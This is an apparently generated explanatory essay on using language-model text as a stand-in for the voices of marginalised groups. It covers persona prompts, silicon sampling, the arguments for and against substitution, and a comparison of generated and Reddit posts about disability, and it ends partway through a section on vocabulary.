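# Generated text as a stand-in for the voices of marginalised groups

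## What a generated stand-in is

A large language model produces text in reply to written instructions, which often ask it to write as somebody else. Researchers ask models to answer interview questions as blind or Black participants, and market research firms ask them to play customers. The generated text is a stand-in when a model writes as a member of a marginalised group and the result is used where a member's own words could have been. Supporters say the practice is fast and cheap and can cover groups that surveys rarely reach. Critics say models portray these groups inaccurately, and some add that even a perfect imitation would take a place that belongs to the people themselves.

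A persona prompt is the instruction that sets the character a model writes as. It can be very short. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, told three models to imagine being "a person with deafness" and to write a social media post. Other prompts include a few biographical details. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 persona prompts, quotes one that opens "You are Shea. You are a 33-year-old woman with Down syndrome". Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, gave 19 interview researchers a template that told GPT-4-turbo to share its "lived experiences and anecdotes", although the model has none.

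### From a prompt to a post

In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting how a forum thread continues means simulating the people in it, with their goals and their ways of writing. A persona prompt uses that ability. Given the words "a person with deafness", the model continues with whatever its training makes probable. Deaf people wrote some of the relevant training text, but so did relatives, doctors and journalists.

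The model gives every candidate for the next token a probability and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw: it raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a sentence begins "Today I feel", and the model gives "excited" 60%, "tired" 30% and "furious" 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves those figures alone. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Bombieri and colleagues chose 1.0 to get varied posts, and ran each prompt ten times. That gives ten draws from one set of probabilities, which is a different thing from ten deaf people. (Some of the newest models no longer expose the setting in this way: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it.)

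After pre-training, a model continues documents but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one widely used method, people rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they ranked higher. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the company's aims for its Claude models as "helpful, honest, harmless", where harmless includes not being offensive. Marks and colleagues describe the result of post-training as a single refined character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with from then on. If they are right, a persona prompt has this very polite Assistant play a second character, such as the deaf woman in the generated post.

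### Three conditions

Text that a model generates counts as stand-in text here when three things are true of it:

1. It speaks in the voice of a member of the group.
2. Someone uses it where a member's words would otherwise have gone.
3. Members were able to supply those words.

The opposite of a generated stand-in is authored text, which a member of the group has written. "Able" in the third condition includes cases where the alternative would be expensive or inconvenient. If a hospital could have interviewed deaf patients but had no budget for interpreters, any interviews it generates instead are still stand-ins. The definition leaves open whether the hospital has a decent excuse.

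A novel with a minority narrator meets the first condition but normally fails the second, because readers of fiction do not take the narrator's statements as a member's report. This is true whether a person or a model wrote the novel. If the book were published as a memoir, it would meet the second condition too. There is one exception for fiction. A publisher who fills a list meant for deaf novelists with generated novels has used them where members' words would have gone.

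A ghostwritten memoir is not a stand-in, even though someone else wrote every sentence. The subject supplied the life story, read the manuscript and put her name to it, so the statements in the book are hers. If she never read it, the book is much closer to a stand-in. A translation is not a stand-in either, because each sentence is based on one that somebody said or wrote. A reader who doubts the translator can check the original, but stand-in text has no original to check.

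A survey average, such as the share of deaf respondents who distrust their doctors, fails the first condition because it describes the group from outside. The same result rewritten as "I don't trust my doctor" meets it. The position statement *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* makes a related distinction between representation *in* data and representation *by* data. An example of representation in data is adding a wide range of names to a dataset so that name-recognition software works for everyone. Stand-in text is representation by data, which models people's identities and how they express them.

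The imagined voice of a dead person is the hardest of these cases. She cannot supply her own words, so the third condition fails for her, but other people may still be able to provide what the text is meant to offer. If a museum generates the recollections of a pupil at a deaf school in the 1950s while former pupils live nearby, the text is a stand-in because those pupils could describe the school themselves. Recollections generated for a pupil of the 1850s who left no letters would be closer to historical fiction.

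### One post, four ways

Take a deaf woman whose interpreter fails to turn up for a hospital appointment, and a post about it on social media.

She might write the post herself. Everything in it is then hers, including the choice to tell the story and any mistakes in the English. Those mistakes matter more than a hearing reader might guess, because written English is a second language for many people who communicate mainly in American Sign Language, and hearing readers judge them by it. Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States, 52 of whom communicated mainly in American Sign Language.

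Or a model might draft the post from her notes for her to approve. Many deaf people already work this way. One of Huffman and colleagues' respondents said that using a model "makes me feel more like myself". Another had spent 15 years away from a hearing family because of communication problems. This respondent now types out the unfiltered message, sends ChatGPT's milder wording and reports less conflict. Respondents with strong English were less enthusiastic, and some interviewees called the output "fake" or "unnatural". On a five-point scale, average comfort with written English rose from 3.6 to 4.0 among signers who used the tools and fell from 4.6 to 4.5 among users whose main language was English, but the overall change was not statistically significant.

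The drafted post does lose something. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model for an essay found the result less in their own voice than people who wrote without one, but were about as satisfied with it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers. The writers routinely endorsed the assisted text as reflecting their views, but readers formed a different picture of the writers and their opinions, and the writers came across as more alike. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring the loss of style by training a program to recognise authors from their original messages, then counting how many percentage points of accuracy it loses once an assistant has rewritten those messages. So the woman's post may sound less like her, and strangers may imagine someone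 a little smoother and more confident, but she is still the one telling them about the hospital.

In another version, a model writes the deaf woman's post from a profile she agreed to, which includes her age, her job, her history with hospitals and perhaps a few years of her old messages. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a self-study of a similar case. Its author uses a device that talks for people who cannot rely on their own speech, with a model trained on the author's entire message history. Because the device logged everything, the author began to self-censor, and slang and dark humour dropped out of the data. Even a profile built from a person's own words can therefore make them seem tamer than they are. The post written from the deaf woman's profile has her general consent and resembles her. But the model may well describe an interpreter failing to turn up on a day when she had no appointment,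 and she could not tell a reader which hospital it was.

The last version starts from only the words "a person with deafness". Bombieri and colleagues combined that phrase with six activities, such as sharing the day's emotions or asking the community a question, and collected 60 posts from each model. Such a post contains what is probable after the phrase, with nothing from any particular woman. The woman at the hospital did not choose the phrase either, and she might not accept it as a description of herself, because it describes a medical condition. Of the 80 people in Huffman and colleagues' survey, 55 identified as Deaf with a capital D, the usual way to claim a culture and a language. The survey circulated mostly within the Deaf community, so the share among all deaf people may be much lower.

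Generated text helps a member of a marginalised group speak if she has read that particular text and made it her own statement, with a real chance to refuse it. Otherwise, it substitutes for her. This distinction doesn't depend on how much of the text the machine wrote. A speech-device user is getting help if they pick each generated phrase before the device says it. A draft that a woman approves is also help, while a post generated from her profile is a substitute unless she reads it first and finds it true.

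This line has a weakness, because people can approve text they don't fully understand. Some of Huffman and colleagues' participants with strong English worried that deaf users less fluent in English would automatically trust a model's output. The woman might approve the courteous English draft without being able to tell whether it still says that she is furious. An explanation of the draft in sign language, a feature that participants asked for, would help her more than better prose.

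### Labels and replacement

Stand-ins differ greatly in how much harm they could do. In most cases, this depends on whether the audience knows that a model generated the text and whether the text adds to what members of the group say or replaces it.

The mildest combination is when people know the text is generated and use it in addition to real voices. Several of the researchers whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed could imagine trying out their questions on a simulated participant before meeting real ones, or letting students practise on one. Even then, they had doubts. One feared that the model's answers would fix a project's direction too early, and another that students would learn to skip building rapport. An example of the worst combination would be a charity that invents a deaf client's story for its fundraising page, tells nobody, and never calls its actual clients.

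The arguments are over mixed cases, where generated text either misleads readers or leaves people out, but not both. When a firm sells user research "without the users", its customers know what they are buying, but the users are still left out. An unlabelled post in a busy forum silences no one in particular, but it misleads everyone who replies to it. A label can tell readers that text is generated, but it does nothing for the people who were never consulted. Meta's "Liv", a generated profile in the character of a Black queer mother, was labelled and still drew anger.

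It is often hard to tell from outside whether a generated text adds to real voices or replaces them, because an interview that never took place leaves no trace. *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* raises the problem that someone has to collect real voices to find out whether the generated ones match them, and it is then unclear why anyone still needs the generated set. The answer has to be that researchers can use a modest real sample to validate a much larger generated one. This addresses only accuracy, and a stand-in can lose other things too.

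### Three kinds of loss

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants with models. It separated practical obstacles, which technical progress might remove, from conflicts inherent in the replacement itself. Dividing the second group again gives three kinds of loss.

Loss of accuracy is a gap between stand-in text and authored text in content, tone or range of views. The smaller the gap, the higher the text's fidelity. Better models might close it, so each measurement applies only to the models tested. For example, Bombieri and colleagues published in 2026 but tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, which date from 2023 and 2024.

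Testimony would be lost even if the generated text were perfectly faithful. Testimony is an assertion that a person offers for others to believe on her word. Suppose a model, given only the phrase "a person with deafness", happened to produce exactly the post the woman would have written about the hospital. The post would describe waiting for an interpreter, but no one behind it would have waited. A reader who believed it would have no one's word to rely on and no one to ask what happened next.

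Loss of control concerns the people whom the text represents. Agnew and colleagues note that participants can withhold data, opt out, express discontent and resist, and that a model in their place cannot do these things for them. When a model replaces participants, its developers make those decisions, or nobody does. A group could regain some control through authorisation, which means granting someone the standing to speak for it. Authorisation is separate from accuracy, so a Deaf association might authorise a fairly inaccurate model while a far more accurate one runs without anyone's permission.

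## The case for letting models write as members of a group

A hospital may have reasons that deserve an answer for generating interviews with deaf patients instead of talking to them. The patients may be tired of explaining themselves, hard to find, or easy to identify once their words are published. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and technical reports and three commercial products that replace human participants with models or propose to. Speed or scale was a reason in 14 of the 16, cost in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harm in six. Ten were in favour overall, five were mixed and one was critical. The reviewers picked prominent proposals, so the counts show which arguments are in circulation but are weak evidence of how common each one is. Three further arguments concern privacy, rehearsal and the lone dissenter in a group.

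Most of these arguments need the same factual premise, that a model's answers resemble the answers the group would give.

### The claim of accuracy

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known defence of that premise. Language models are often criticised for absorbing the prejudices of the people whose text they learn from. Argyle, Busby and colleagues argued that this tendency could also be useful, because if a model has absorbed the outlooks of many different groups, the right prompt should bring out each one. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, which they defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in particular human groups. They said explicitly that it does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual.

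They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the person's background from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the background in the prompt. The links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical pass mark for any of these criteria.

The tests used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and covered American politics. Each prompt was a short first-person backstory based on a real survey respondent, with details such as race, gender, age and party. In one study the model listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged these lists alongside human ones without knowing which were which. They took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the generated lists to be human. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human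 lists but only 52.8% of the generated ones. Another study gave the model eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict a twelfth. The links between answers were close in strength to those in the human data.

The most striking results were for votes, where the correlation between GPT-3's predictions and people's reported votes was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 across three presidential elections. For independents it was only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' reported votes in 2012, but Black Americans vote so heavily for Democrats that a program answering "Democrat" every time would have come close to that. The correlation, which is harder to inflate this way, was 0.71 for Black respondents and 0.87 for white ones.

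Internet text over-represents some people, and Argyle and colleagues had a correction for this, which they called silicon sampling. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall share of votes is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all the backstories. They took P(B), the mix of backstories, from a real national survey, and only P(V | B), how a person with that backstory votes, from the model. This makes sure that a simulated sample contains the right number of deaf people. It does nothing to make the model answer as deaf people would.

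Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use models "prior to or in the absence of human data" once they had established the models' fidelity for a topic. Most of their examples were of the first kind, such as trying out question wordings before a survey. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) quotes others who went further, proposing to "supplant human participants for data collection" and to "replace humans" in design research.

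Newer models have not settled the matter in favour of the bolder proposals. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 real survey respondents from 28 European countries, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those people's own answers. The generated answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than the real people's answers were, but their correlation with the matched person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Real people who share an age, a country and a set of values still disagree a great deal, and most of that disagreement was missing from the generated answers. Running the same prompt again did not restore it, since the variation between runs was only about 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles leave unexplained.

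Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's full set of answers as a point and measured how far real respondents were from the nearest generated one, concentrating on the people who were hardest to match. A score of 1 means the generated sample comes as close as another sample of real people would. Six models, including gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. A crude baseline that drew every answer separately from the human totals, ignoring whether one person could hold all those views, did better than all six. However, the baseline had an unfair advantage because it drew on the same respondents it had to match. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap in some settings.

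In a test with political headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models could identify whether an effect exists and its direction, but could not reliably estimate its size or how much it varies across groups. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how the match with human data changes with the researcher's choice of model, temperature, amount of demographic detail and method of sampling answers on a scale.

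So the premise is partly true. Models can often give a fair average for a large, well-surveyed population, but they represent the variation within it poorly. How much this matters depends on what the generated text is for.

### Sparing people distress and unpaid explaining

Research on suicide, abuse or discrimination can hurt the people who take part. Members of marginalised groups are also repeatedly asked to explain their lives, often without pay. A model suffers no distress and needs no payment. If its answers are good enough, a researcher who still asks people causes harm for no benefit.

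Agnew and colleagues oppose substitution but concede part of this. They think models' technical faults undermine the arguments based on speed, cost and diversity, but not the argument based on protecting people from harm, because a researcher might accept worse data to avoid hurting anyone.

But worse data can hurt the same people later. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, called the idea of simulated participants "so incredibly risky" in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* The article's example is suicide research, where unrepresentative answers could misdirect treatments and policies. Nobody can withdraw from a treatment guideline based on invented patients the way a participant can stop a badly run interview.

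Stereotype research is a good test because it makes people dwell on demeaning ideas, which is an ethical reason to use a model instead. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 human annotators and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women, among others, more negatively than the humans did, and rated groups such as white heterosexual men more positively. Model ratings typically differed from human ratings by 1.5 to 2 times a baseline taken from variation within the human ratings. Every model's accuracy was also uneven for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, where a ratio comparing accuracy across groups fell below four-fifths.

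These annotators were judging groups from outside, so the study doesn't show how well a model would speak as a Black transgender woman. But it shows that replacing people in a sensitive study can bias the results against the groups the replacement was supposed to protect.

Researchers can also spare people the work of explaining themselves without using a model. Plenty of disabled and queer people have already done so in blogs, memoirs and published interviews, which researchers can read without asking them to do more. If people object that this work is unpaid, researchers can pay them. Agnew and colleagues reply that even if people would rather leave the explaining to a model, someone should ask them first.

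### Reaching small or hidden groups cheaply

Researchers who want to survey 200 members of a small minority may have to contact many thousands of people to find them. There is no list to sample from when members of a group hide because of stigma or the law. Since budgets are limited, researchers can often realistically choose only between a generated sample and no sample.

Generating responses with a model saves money. GPT-3 produced the word lists in Argyle and colleagues' first study for $29. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to generate 30 simulated versions of each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents, 60,360 in all. This cost about $604 when the model answered the questions in small batches and about $302 when it answered them all at once. The cheaper method was no less accurate. Both methods produced moderately accurate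 averages, but their answers varied too little and distorted how opinions relate to one another.

But the evidence of accuracy comes from populations that surveys can already reach. Kumagae and Kaneko list probing the reactions of hard-to-recruit groups as a typical use of simulated respondents. In their own test, they reasonably required at least 100 real respondents for every combination of attributes. A group too hidden to survey can never appear in such a test, so the saving is largest for groups where the size of the error is unknown.

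What evidence exists for smaller groups is discouraging. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, ran the same questions with and without a description of the respondent. The description hardly changed overall accuracy:

| Model | Exact matches without a persona | Exact matches with a persona |
|---|---|---|
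| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would score 27.3%. The largest changes, both improvements and declines, tended to come in the smallest groups. These are small models, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a current frontier model might well do better. But that would still be hard to check, because the US sample included about 16 Muslims and 14 Hindus, far too few to tell whether a persona prompt had helped. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work in Singapore in which simulated respondents were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

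Supporters can point to a better result, in which agents scored 85% at reproducing people's answers to a large US social survey. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026), a paper about disability, objects that this performance assumes the people being simulated come from the best-documented populations. A more basic limitation is that the developers built the agents from interviews with 1,052 real people, which is the expense that a generated sample was meant to avoid.

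### Protecting privacy

In a small group, a few details can identify someone. "A deaf nurse in her fifties" may be anonymous in London but recognisable in a small town. Removing her name doesn't help there, and removing the details may ruin the account. If a model generates the nurse's interview, there is no real person for an employer or relative to recognise.

The privacy argument is strongest when the text is least informative. A model that has only the phrase "a person with deafness" to go on exposes nobody. To reflect real lives more closely, developers must give the model real accounts, and its output may then resemble an actual person. Kumagae and Kaneko point out this conflict in their own field. Their measure penalises a generated sample for being too far from real respondents, whereas a standard privacy measure treats a generated record as risky when it is too close to a real one.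 An accurate description of someone with an unusual combination of traits comes close to identifying them.

The protection also covers only some people. The nurse in the interview is safe, but people whose posts were used as training data had little say in it. Kapania and colleagues describe this as dispossession, in which companies turn the knowledge and labour of marginalised groups into proprietary systems that give little back. A false claim about deaf nurses can also lead to a real deaf nurse losing her job, whether or not the text names her.

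Privacy does justify some limited uses. A university could generate an example interview to teach students how to code transcripts, so that no real participant's painful experiences become classroom material. The interview has to look realistic for this exercise, but it doesn't have to be true of anyone.

### Rehearsing difficult conversations

The Trevor Project, an American charity that runs suicide prevention services for LGBTQ young people, has trained counsellors with simulated young people since 2021. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* describes the first character, "Riley", as struggling to come out as genderqueer. According to The Trevor Project (2021), Riley is an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina, and a second character, "Drew", is in their early 20s, lives in California and faces harassment. Trainees do their first two role-plays with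 the simulator, in their own time, and later ones with staff. Young people who contact the charity always reach a human counsellor.

The reasoning is hard to fault. People get better at these conversations by having them, and beginners make mistakes. A mistake with a suicidal teenager could be fatal, so beginners should practise on something that can't be hurt. Dan Fichter, then the charity's head of AI, said in a story carried by the California television station KEYT that "feeling the feelings" of such a conversation is a different way of learning from reading handbooks.

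Before 2021, trainees practised with trainers who pretended to be teenagers. The simulator, Riley, now takes that role, and its developers built it partly from thousands of transcripts of role-plays between trainers and volunteers. Young people in crisis never did this job, and nobody would want them to. Riley is therefore hardly a stand-in by the three conditions set out earlier.

Trainees may still expect the next genderqueer teenager to resemble Riley, although a trainer's performance could have the same effect. Sam Dorison, who worked on the simulator and later co-founded a company that sells similar ones, says in Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* that the communities portrayed "must be involved in the development". Dorison also reports that trainees arrived better prepared for the later role-plays with staff, but this is the impression of someone with a commercial interest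 in simulators. The Trevor Project says more than 1,000 counsellors trained with the simulator in its first year, but that figure doesn't measure how well they went on to counsel.

### Giving cover to a lone dissenter

A junior employee who disagrees with three senior colleagues has good reason to keep quiet. An anonymous suggestion box is little help in a group of four, where everyone can work out who wrote the note. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot designed to solve this. The dissenter sends a private message to the chatbot, which rewords the point and posts it as its own opinion. The chatbot also posts objections it generated itself, so colleagues can't tell which came from a person.

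The same research group then tried the idea out. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Every group made one decision without the chatbot and one with it. In some groups the chatbot only raised its own objections. In the others it also relayed the junior's messages. The juniors rated the experience on seven-point scales:

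| Juniors' average rating | No chatbot | Chatbot's own objections | Objections and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay, which was the purpose of the original design, made juniors feel worse. Interviews suggest this was because seniors discounted what they took to be a machine's opinion ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and the juniors watched their own arguments get ignored. A chatbot that merely disagreed with the seniors did better, apparently because the junior was no longer the only one objecting.

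"Minority" here means outnumbered in opinion, and the researchers assigned the roles at random for 20-minute tasks, so the situation is quite different from that of a Black employee in a white team. But the result should worry anyone who hopes that a machine can speak up on such a person's behalf. The group heard the junior member's view but gave it less weight because no colleague seemed to stand behind it, and the part of the system that helped didn't speak for anybody.

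### Adding silenced voices, and the problem of checking them

The most ambitious argument is about justice. Archives, surveys and training data leave some people out, and decisions based on them leave the same people out again. If a model can reproduce those people's perspectives when properly prompted, adding generated voices would make the record fairer. *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* presents this argument in order to question it. The paper also warns that demographic labels in persona prompts may introduce the stereotypes that cause listeners to discount people (philosophers call this epistemic injustice).

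A model might piece together a neglected view from scattered traces, so the objection that it learned from the record that omitted these people isn't decisive. The verification problem is harder to answer, because checking a generated voice requires the real one, which makes the generated one unnecessary.

Researchers can interview a few real people and use a model to extend the results to a larger group. Suppose a researcher has background profiles of 2,000 deaf adults and can afford to interview 100, chosen at random. A model predicts from the profiles that 70% of the 2,000 distrust doctors. For the 100 people interviewed, it predicted 72%, but the true figure was 57%. The researcher therefore subtracts the 15-point error from the overall estimate, which gives 55%. This works even if the model is badly biased, because the interviews measure the bias. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025)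 develops a more sophisticated method that combines imperfect persona ratings with human ones.

How much does the model add to the 100 interviews? That depends on r, the correlation between its predictions and the same people's real answers. With the best possible weighting and a very large pool of profiles, n interviews become worth

n / (1 − r²)

interviews. At the correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 interviews are worth about 108. Doubling their value would take a correlation of about 0.71. Within a single marginalised group the correlation would probably be below 0.28, because some of the model's success comes from telling different kinds of people apart. So the verification problem does fail here, but with the models tested so far the prize is about eight interviews.

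The correction also works only on numbers. A researcher can subtract 15 points from a percentage but can't correct an invented story about a hospital appointment that way. Although extending a sample can improve an estimate of how many deaf people distrust their doctors, it can't supply a deaf person's account of why.

Another option is to check a model once and then rely on it for new questions, but its accuracy may often not carry over. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a survey simulator adapted to a small pilot sample. The simulator's agreement with patterns in the human responses was 0.85 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 among conservatives, a subgroup small enough to make that figure uncertain. Opinions also change after training ends. Agnew and colleagues cite social media users' worries about privacy, which shifted in March 2018 in a way that a model trained earlier could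 not have predicted.

The problem disappears when real people are about to answer anyway. A researcher who tries a questionnaire on a model first may find that two questions get identical answers, which is worth checking. If the model's answers were misleading, the real responses will soon show it.

### Adding to real voices or replacing them

Taken to their conclusion, the arguments about sparing people and protecting their privacy support replacing people with generated text, because the benefit comes from not asking someone. A project that generates 50 interviews and also conducts the 50 real ones spares nobody. Leaving people out is justified only if the generated answers are accurate for that group on that subject, and checking this means asking members of the group the questions they were supposed to be spared. The argument from low cost has the same problem when the real sample is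 cut to zero.

In a weaker form, all three support adding generated text to real research. Researchers can try questions on a model and remove the clumsy or hurtful ones before any person hears them, and a shorter questionnaire costs less and collects fewer private details. Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested to Scientific American that researchers might use generated data for preliminary tests and set it aside once the real study begins. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* accepts models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if someone validates the output against human data. Even Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, whose 2025 article warns that models misportray and flatten identity groups, allow that using models to supplement human participants can be justified.

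Using a model for rehearsal or to generate objections doesn't require replacing people. A trainee can practise on Riley, and a chatbot can challenge senior staff, without any member of a group losing a chance to speak. The argument about silenced voices cannot support replacement at all, because the aim is to get missing people into the record and a generated substitute leaves them as absent as before.

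The hardest case for this division is a study too dangerous to run with real people. Aher and colleagues, whose proposal Agnew and colleagues reviewed, give the example of experiments on what to say to a suicidal person. Generated answers would not replace any participants, because no ethics board would allow the study with real people. The answers might suggest which responses deserve cautious study by other means. But nobody could check them directly, so a crisis line that changed its script because of them would be running the prohibited experiment on its callers.

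## Posts about disability: generated and authored text compared

In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) compared the emotional tone of generated posts with that of disabled people's posts on Reddit. An extended version, published in May 2026, adds a comparison of vocabulary and a set of posts generated for personas with no stated disability. The generated posts were far more cheerful than the real ones. Some of that gap probably arises because the models were writing introductions, while many of the Reddit users were asking for help.

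### The two sets of posts

Besides "a person with deafness", the personas had autism, blindness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability". Every prompt asked for a post "introducing yourself" and doing one of six activities, most of which involved sharing something. Running each of the 36 prompts ten times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral produced 1,080 posts, 360 per model. Bombieri and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts vague because a more detailed description could have introduced its own stereotypes.

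The authored posts came from six forums: r/disability, r/blind, r/autism, r/depression, r/deaf and r/cerebralpalsy. Relatives, doctors and scientists also post there, so Mixtral first picked out posts in which the writer used the first person and mentioned a disability or illness of their own. Mixtral was right only 78% of the time, so three people checked a random 1,550 of the posts it had picked and kept 1,250. On 50 posts that all three judged separately, they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement).

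The generated posts are similar in length to the Reddit posts, averaging 238 tokens compared with 208. About a sixth of the Reddit posts came from r/depression, and the same share of prompts described a person with depression.

### Tone

Bombieri and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of ratings from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). It adjusts for features such as negation and adds up the ratings. If the total is x, the score for the post is

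x / √(x² + 15),

which always lies between −1 and 1. They counted a post as positive if it scored above 0.05 and negative if it scored below −0.05. This is a low bar. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, which gives a score of 0.44 by itself, so a post whose ratings cancel out except for one "good" counts as positive.

By this measure, 99.72% of GPT-4o-mini's posts were positive, or all but one of the 360. Gemini had the lowest share of the models, at 96.39%, or all but 13. Of disabled people's own posts on Reddit, 53.06% were negative and nearly all the others were positive.

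VADER tends to score text about disability too negatively. Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, took sentences about disability from Reddit and Twitter and replaced the words "disability" and "disabled" with other terms. The average VADER score was −0.27 with clinical terms such as "hearing loss", −0.13 with everyday terms such as "deaf", and 0.02 with terms for people who aren't disabled. In an earlier test, *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), "depression" and "attention deficit disorder" lowered scores more than the other clinical terms did. A calm post by someone who mentions her depression therefore scores lower than its tone warrants, and the true share of negative posts on Reddit may be lower than 53%.

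However, this bias can't explain the gap. The generated posts scored as positive even though they name the same conditions and use "blindness", "palsy" and "depression" more often than the Reddit posts do.

A second measure, EmoLex, is a list that links words to eight emotions. For each post, Bombieri and colleagues calculated what proportion of its listed words belonged to each emotion. The generated posts had more words for joy, trust, surprise and anticipation, and the Reddit posts had more for anger, disgust, fear and sadness. EmoLex ignores context, so "not happy" counts towards joy. It also contains some odd entries, such as "august", which was one of the emotion words that distinguished the Reddit posts and presumably referred to the month. The EmoLex result agrees with VADER's, but it is weak as independent confirmation because both measures depend on lists of words.

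### Signs of depression

For depression, Bombieri and colleagues used a classifier that Poświata and Perełkiewicz (2022) built for a competition and described in *OPI@LT-EDI-ACL2022*. It came first of 31 entries. The classifier was trained on Reddit posts already labelled as not depressed, moderately depressed or severely depressed, and it sorts posts into the same three classes.

The classifier marked 26.26% of the Reddit posts as moderately depressed and 20.42% as severely depressed, or 46.68% together. It marked 4.17% of Gemini's posts, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's as moderately depressed, and no generated posts as severely depressed. Bombieri and colleagues add in the conference paper that all the generated posts marked as moderately depressed came from personas with depression.

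Posts from r/depression may have raised the Reddit figure, but the classifier must also have marked at least 36% of the posts from the other five forums. The six forums' counts add up to 1,249 posts, one fewer than the stated total, and 46.68% of 1,249 is 583. If the classifier marked all 204 posts from r/depression, it marked 583 − 204 = 379 of the other 1,045. If it missed any posts from r/depression, the share elsewhere was higher.

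| Source | Marked as depressed: depression personas or r/depression | Marked as depressed: all other posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Mixtral | 1 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Reddit | at most 204 of 204 | at least 379 of 1,045 |

The posts from r/depression don't explain the difference. Among posts by or about people with other disabilities, the classifier marked at least 36% of the real posts and none of the 900 generated ones.

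The 36% figure is a minimum for what the classifier marked as depression, but the share of writers who were depressed could be well below it. Poświata and Perełkiewicz report an accuracy of only 65.8% on the competition's test posts. The classifier's most common mistake was labelling moderate cases as severe, which does not affect the combined figure. But it also often confused moderate cases with posts that showed no depression. About 62% of its training posts had one of the two depression labels, so it may have learned to find depression too readily.

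The classifier may also overlook depression in a model's tidier prose. In one post written as a person with depression, Mixtral described days when getting out of bed was a struggle and sadness that came without warning. Many readers would recognise depression in that, yet the classifier detected it in only one of Mixtral's 60 posts for this persona. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table, but there would be no difference only if the classifier were badly wrong in opposite directions on the two sets.

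### Vocabulary and plot

To find the words that set the two collections apart, Bombieri and colleagues calculated a z-score for each word. This compares how often the word appears in each collection and allows for the fact that small counts are unreliable. The generated and Reddit collections are almost the same size, at roughly 257,000 and 259,000 tokens. For collections of equal size, if a word appears a times in one and b times in the other, then approximately

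z = ln(a / b) / √(1/a + 1/b).

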